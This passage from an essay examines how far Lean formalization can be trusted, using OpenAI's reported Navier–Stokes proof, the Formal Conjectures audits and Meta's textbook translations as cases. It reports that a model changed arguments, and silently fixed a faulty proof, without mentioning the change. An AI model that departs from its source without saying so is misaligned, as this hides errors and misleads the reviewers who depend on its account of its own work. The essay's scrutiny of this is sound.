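Nobody has to read those intermediate theorems to trust the result. A wrong definition that appears only inside the proof can waste effort, but it can't change what the theorem says. If an agent had defined some advanced object wrongly halfway through, the later steps would either have failed or have validly proved the same statement about whole numbers.

### Theorems about new objects

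Mechanical checking helps less when a theorem is about objects that no library defines. Suppose the theorem's statement uses m new definitions, each wrong with probability δ, independently of the others. The chain model then applies to definitions instead of steps, and the probability that all the definitions are correct is (1 − δ)ᵐ.

| New definitions | All right if δ = 1% | All right if δ = 0.1% |
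|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

This is still a large gain. At an error rate of 0.1%, a proof with 10,000 steps has a 0.005% chance of being sound, while 50 definitions have a 95% chance of all being right. But the risk now grows with novelty, contrary to premise 4.

The maintainers of the prize-problem collection say that a faithful statement of the Hodge conjecture needs a topology on a variety's complex points, a way of splitting the variety's cohomology into parts, and two further constructions, none of which Mathlib has. Their statement of the Yang–Mills problem is also incomplete. It did not tie the formal objects closely enough to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity, so a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the part about existence. Anyone who formalizes a result about Yang–Mills theory therefore has to supply many definitions,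 and the physicists who compared OpenAI's formalization with the problem had to judge those definitions as well as the final statement.

The chain model overstates the risk from wrong definitions in one respect. A wrong definition often makes a theorem false or harder to prove, and then the kernel will probably never receive a proof of it. Only a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier to prove is likely to produce false confidence.

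### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether fluid motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it need not. The company's internal model had described a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. A vortex in the fluid spirals inward, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up, until its speed becomes infinite in finite time, although its total energy stays finite. OpenAI claimed alternatives C, which concerns fluid filling all of space, and D, which concerns periodic flow.

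OpenAI launched the search on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Its agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, and the company then gave that solution to agents working on Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize the result and check it in Lean. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalizing the 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, assuming 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as long for a research page.

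OpenAI took the formal statement from a public collection of problems in Lean, led by researchers at Google DeepMind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, reports that OpenAI made only technical changes to the statement, such as changes in notation. The system that wrote the proof therefore did not choose what it had to prove, so it is much less likely to have proved something easier.

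Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is fair to say of the Lean proof, but OpenAI had also published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose, and readers could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper too.

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two arguments differ. Their first example is a lemma about undoing a derivative. To control m derivatives of the result, the informal proof requires m + 4 derivatives of the original function, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. The difference comes from how each proof bounds a two-dimensional series. The terms shrink like 1/|k|³ in the informal proof and like 1/|k|⁴ in Lean. Both series converge, because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. The informal estimate may therefore be sound, but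 the Lean theorem is weaker and doesn't establish it.

In the second example, the Lean version changes both an intermediate claim and its proof. The claim is used to show that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity, and it bounds the effect of pressure in the outer part of a large region. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. Lean's bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities.

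Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Anders Hansen, a mathematician at Cambridge, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

### Two questions about one proof

The dispute is easier to follow if one separates whether the theorem is proved from whether the written argument is the one Lean checked. The Navier–Stokes theorem is proved if the formal statement is faithful and the checkers are sound. But the written argument differs from the one Lean checked in at least two places, so the 166 pages still need review.

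The second question takes more reading to answer, because people have to compare every lemma with its formal version, whereas to confirm the theorem they only have to compare one formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. Suppose the paper had 150 lemmas and 140 of them had exact counterparts proved in Lean. Those 140 would be true even if some of their written proofs were flawed, and referees could concentrate on the other ten and on how the lemmas fit together. We can't tell from two published mismatches how close the Navier–Stokes paper comes to this. We should also expect some mismatches, since human formalizers change arguments too, as they did in Flyspeck.

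Automatic formalization makes unreported changes more likely. A model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, but the kernel does not check whether the code follows the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to formalize this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)².

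Human formalizers who get stuck on a bad step often report it, and their reports supply much of the evidence about errors in published proofs. A model that repairs the step without mentioning it removes that evidence. Developers could ask the model to list every departure from the text, but someone would have to check the list. Kevin Buzzard made a related complaint at the Royal Society in October, that the AI labs were doing only part of the job.

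### How often formal statements are wrong

The best figures in these sources come from Formal Conjectures, which has 7,559 statements written by people, AI systems, or both. Its maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 and found that 14 did not match the intended statement. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.

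Only those three could make someone believe a stronger theorem had been proved. But 14% is a minimum, since the audit may have missed some faults, and half of the set was textbook results and simple supporting statements. If all 14 faults were among the 50 research results, the rate for those would be 28%. These are not error rates for automatic formalization alone, because people wrote many of the statements and reviewed all of them.

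As with kernel exploits, misstatements can be much more common among *proved* statements than in the whole collection when the correctly stated problems are hard. Suppose errors make three of 100 statements far easier than intended, and the other 97 are famous open problems. If a system proves all three and only two of the others, three of its five accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem. The maintainers' experience fits this pattern. They regularly run AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on the whole collection, and the proofs and disproofs it finds mainly expose misstatements.

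By the autumn of 2026 they had corrected 291 misstatements. At least 83% arose in translation from text that was accurate and explicit. In other cases the text was wrong or left a condition unstated. For example, Erdős Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that no (k − 2)th power divides. Several attempts to formalize it showed that the published question needed extra conditions, including one that ruled out some values of k.

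A more ambitious project did far worse, at least according to its critics. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that the proved results in an algebraic geometry book were exactly those that Mathlib already contained. These complaints concern particular books, not a random sample of the 26. But Meta had checked fidelity mainly with other AI systems, and those checks evidently missed a great deal.

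Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always decide whether a text can be translated faithfully, even with a hypothetical machine that solves the halting problem. Their example is a text that defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution. If every n has a solution, the number does not exist, but a careless Lean translation sets it to 0 by default, and statements about it can still be proved. The theorem is about a translator that must give the right answer for every possible text. People can't do that either, and a translator that sometimes replied "I can't tell" would avoid the difficulty. The result therefore gives little indication of how often models will misstate the theorems that mathematicians actually write.

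### Ways to check a statement

The easiest check is to prove small facts about each new definition. The faulty definition of a perfect number fails when someone tries to prove that 6 is perfect, because the divisors of 6, including 6 itself, add up to 12. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests or basic facts of this kind. Tests work well when a definition is wrong in ordinary cases but can miss a rare exception. In the *Annals* dataset described earlier, one theorem about random polynomials was false only in degree 2, so tests in degrees 3 and 4 would have passed.

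A prover can also test the statement by looking for a disproof, a suspiciously short proof or a contradiction among the hypotheses. Buzzard contributed the Lean proof that the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture was vacuous. If a proof already exists, people can see which hypotheses it uses. A formal version of Erdős Problem 124 mistakenly included an extra hypothesis that would have weakened the theorem, but the AI-generated proof didn't use it.

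In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement into ordinary language so that someone can compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this second translation may be unfaithful too. It may also be too imprecise to reveal an error. A model might describe the faulty definition above as "a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors", and many readers would accept that because people often leave out "other than itself".

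Library definitions are safer than new ones because many people have used them and proved theorems about them. When a new definition is unavoidable, its author can sometimes prove that it agrees with an existing one. The prize-problem collection, for example, includes a proof that its statement of the Riemann Hypothesis agrees with Mathlib's. However, a mistake in a widely used library definition would affect every theorem stated with it.

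Expert review can catch faults that the other methods miss, but it is not reliable enough alone. Formal Conjectures requires a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to approve every contribution, yet the audit still found at least 14 faults in 100 statements. The maintainers give no separate error rates for tests, prover runs or comparison by language models, so it is unclear which would have caught the most. Language models can help, since they found missing assumptions in seven of the *Annals* papers.

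It also helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Formal Conjectures already had statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem, a question about six-dimensional spheres, when a counterexample to the first and a solution to the second were announced. Formal proofs based on those existing statements then confirmed both results. This is much harder for theorems that an AI system formulates itself. If the system writes the theorem, the definitions and the Lean version together, there is no earlier statement to compare them with, and a misunderstanding of the subject can appear in all three.
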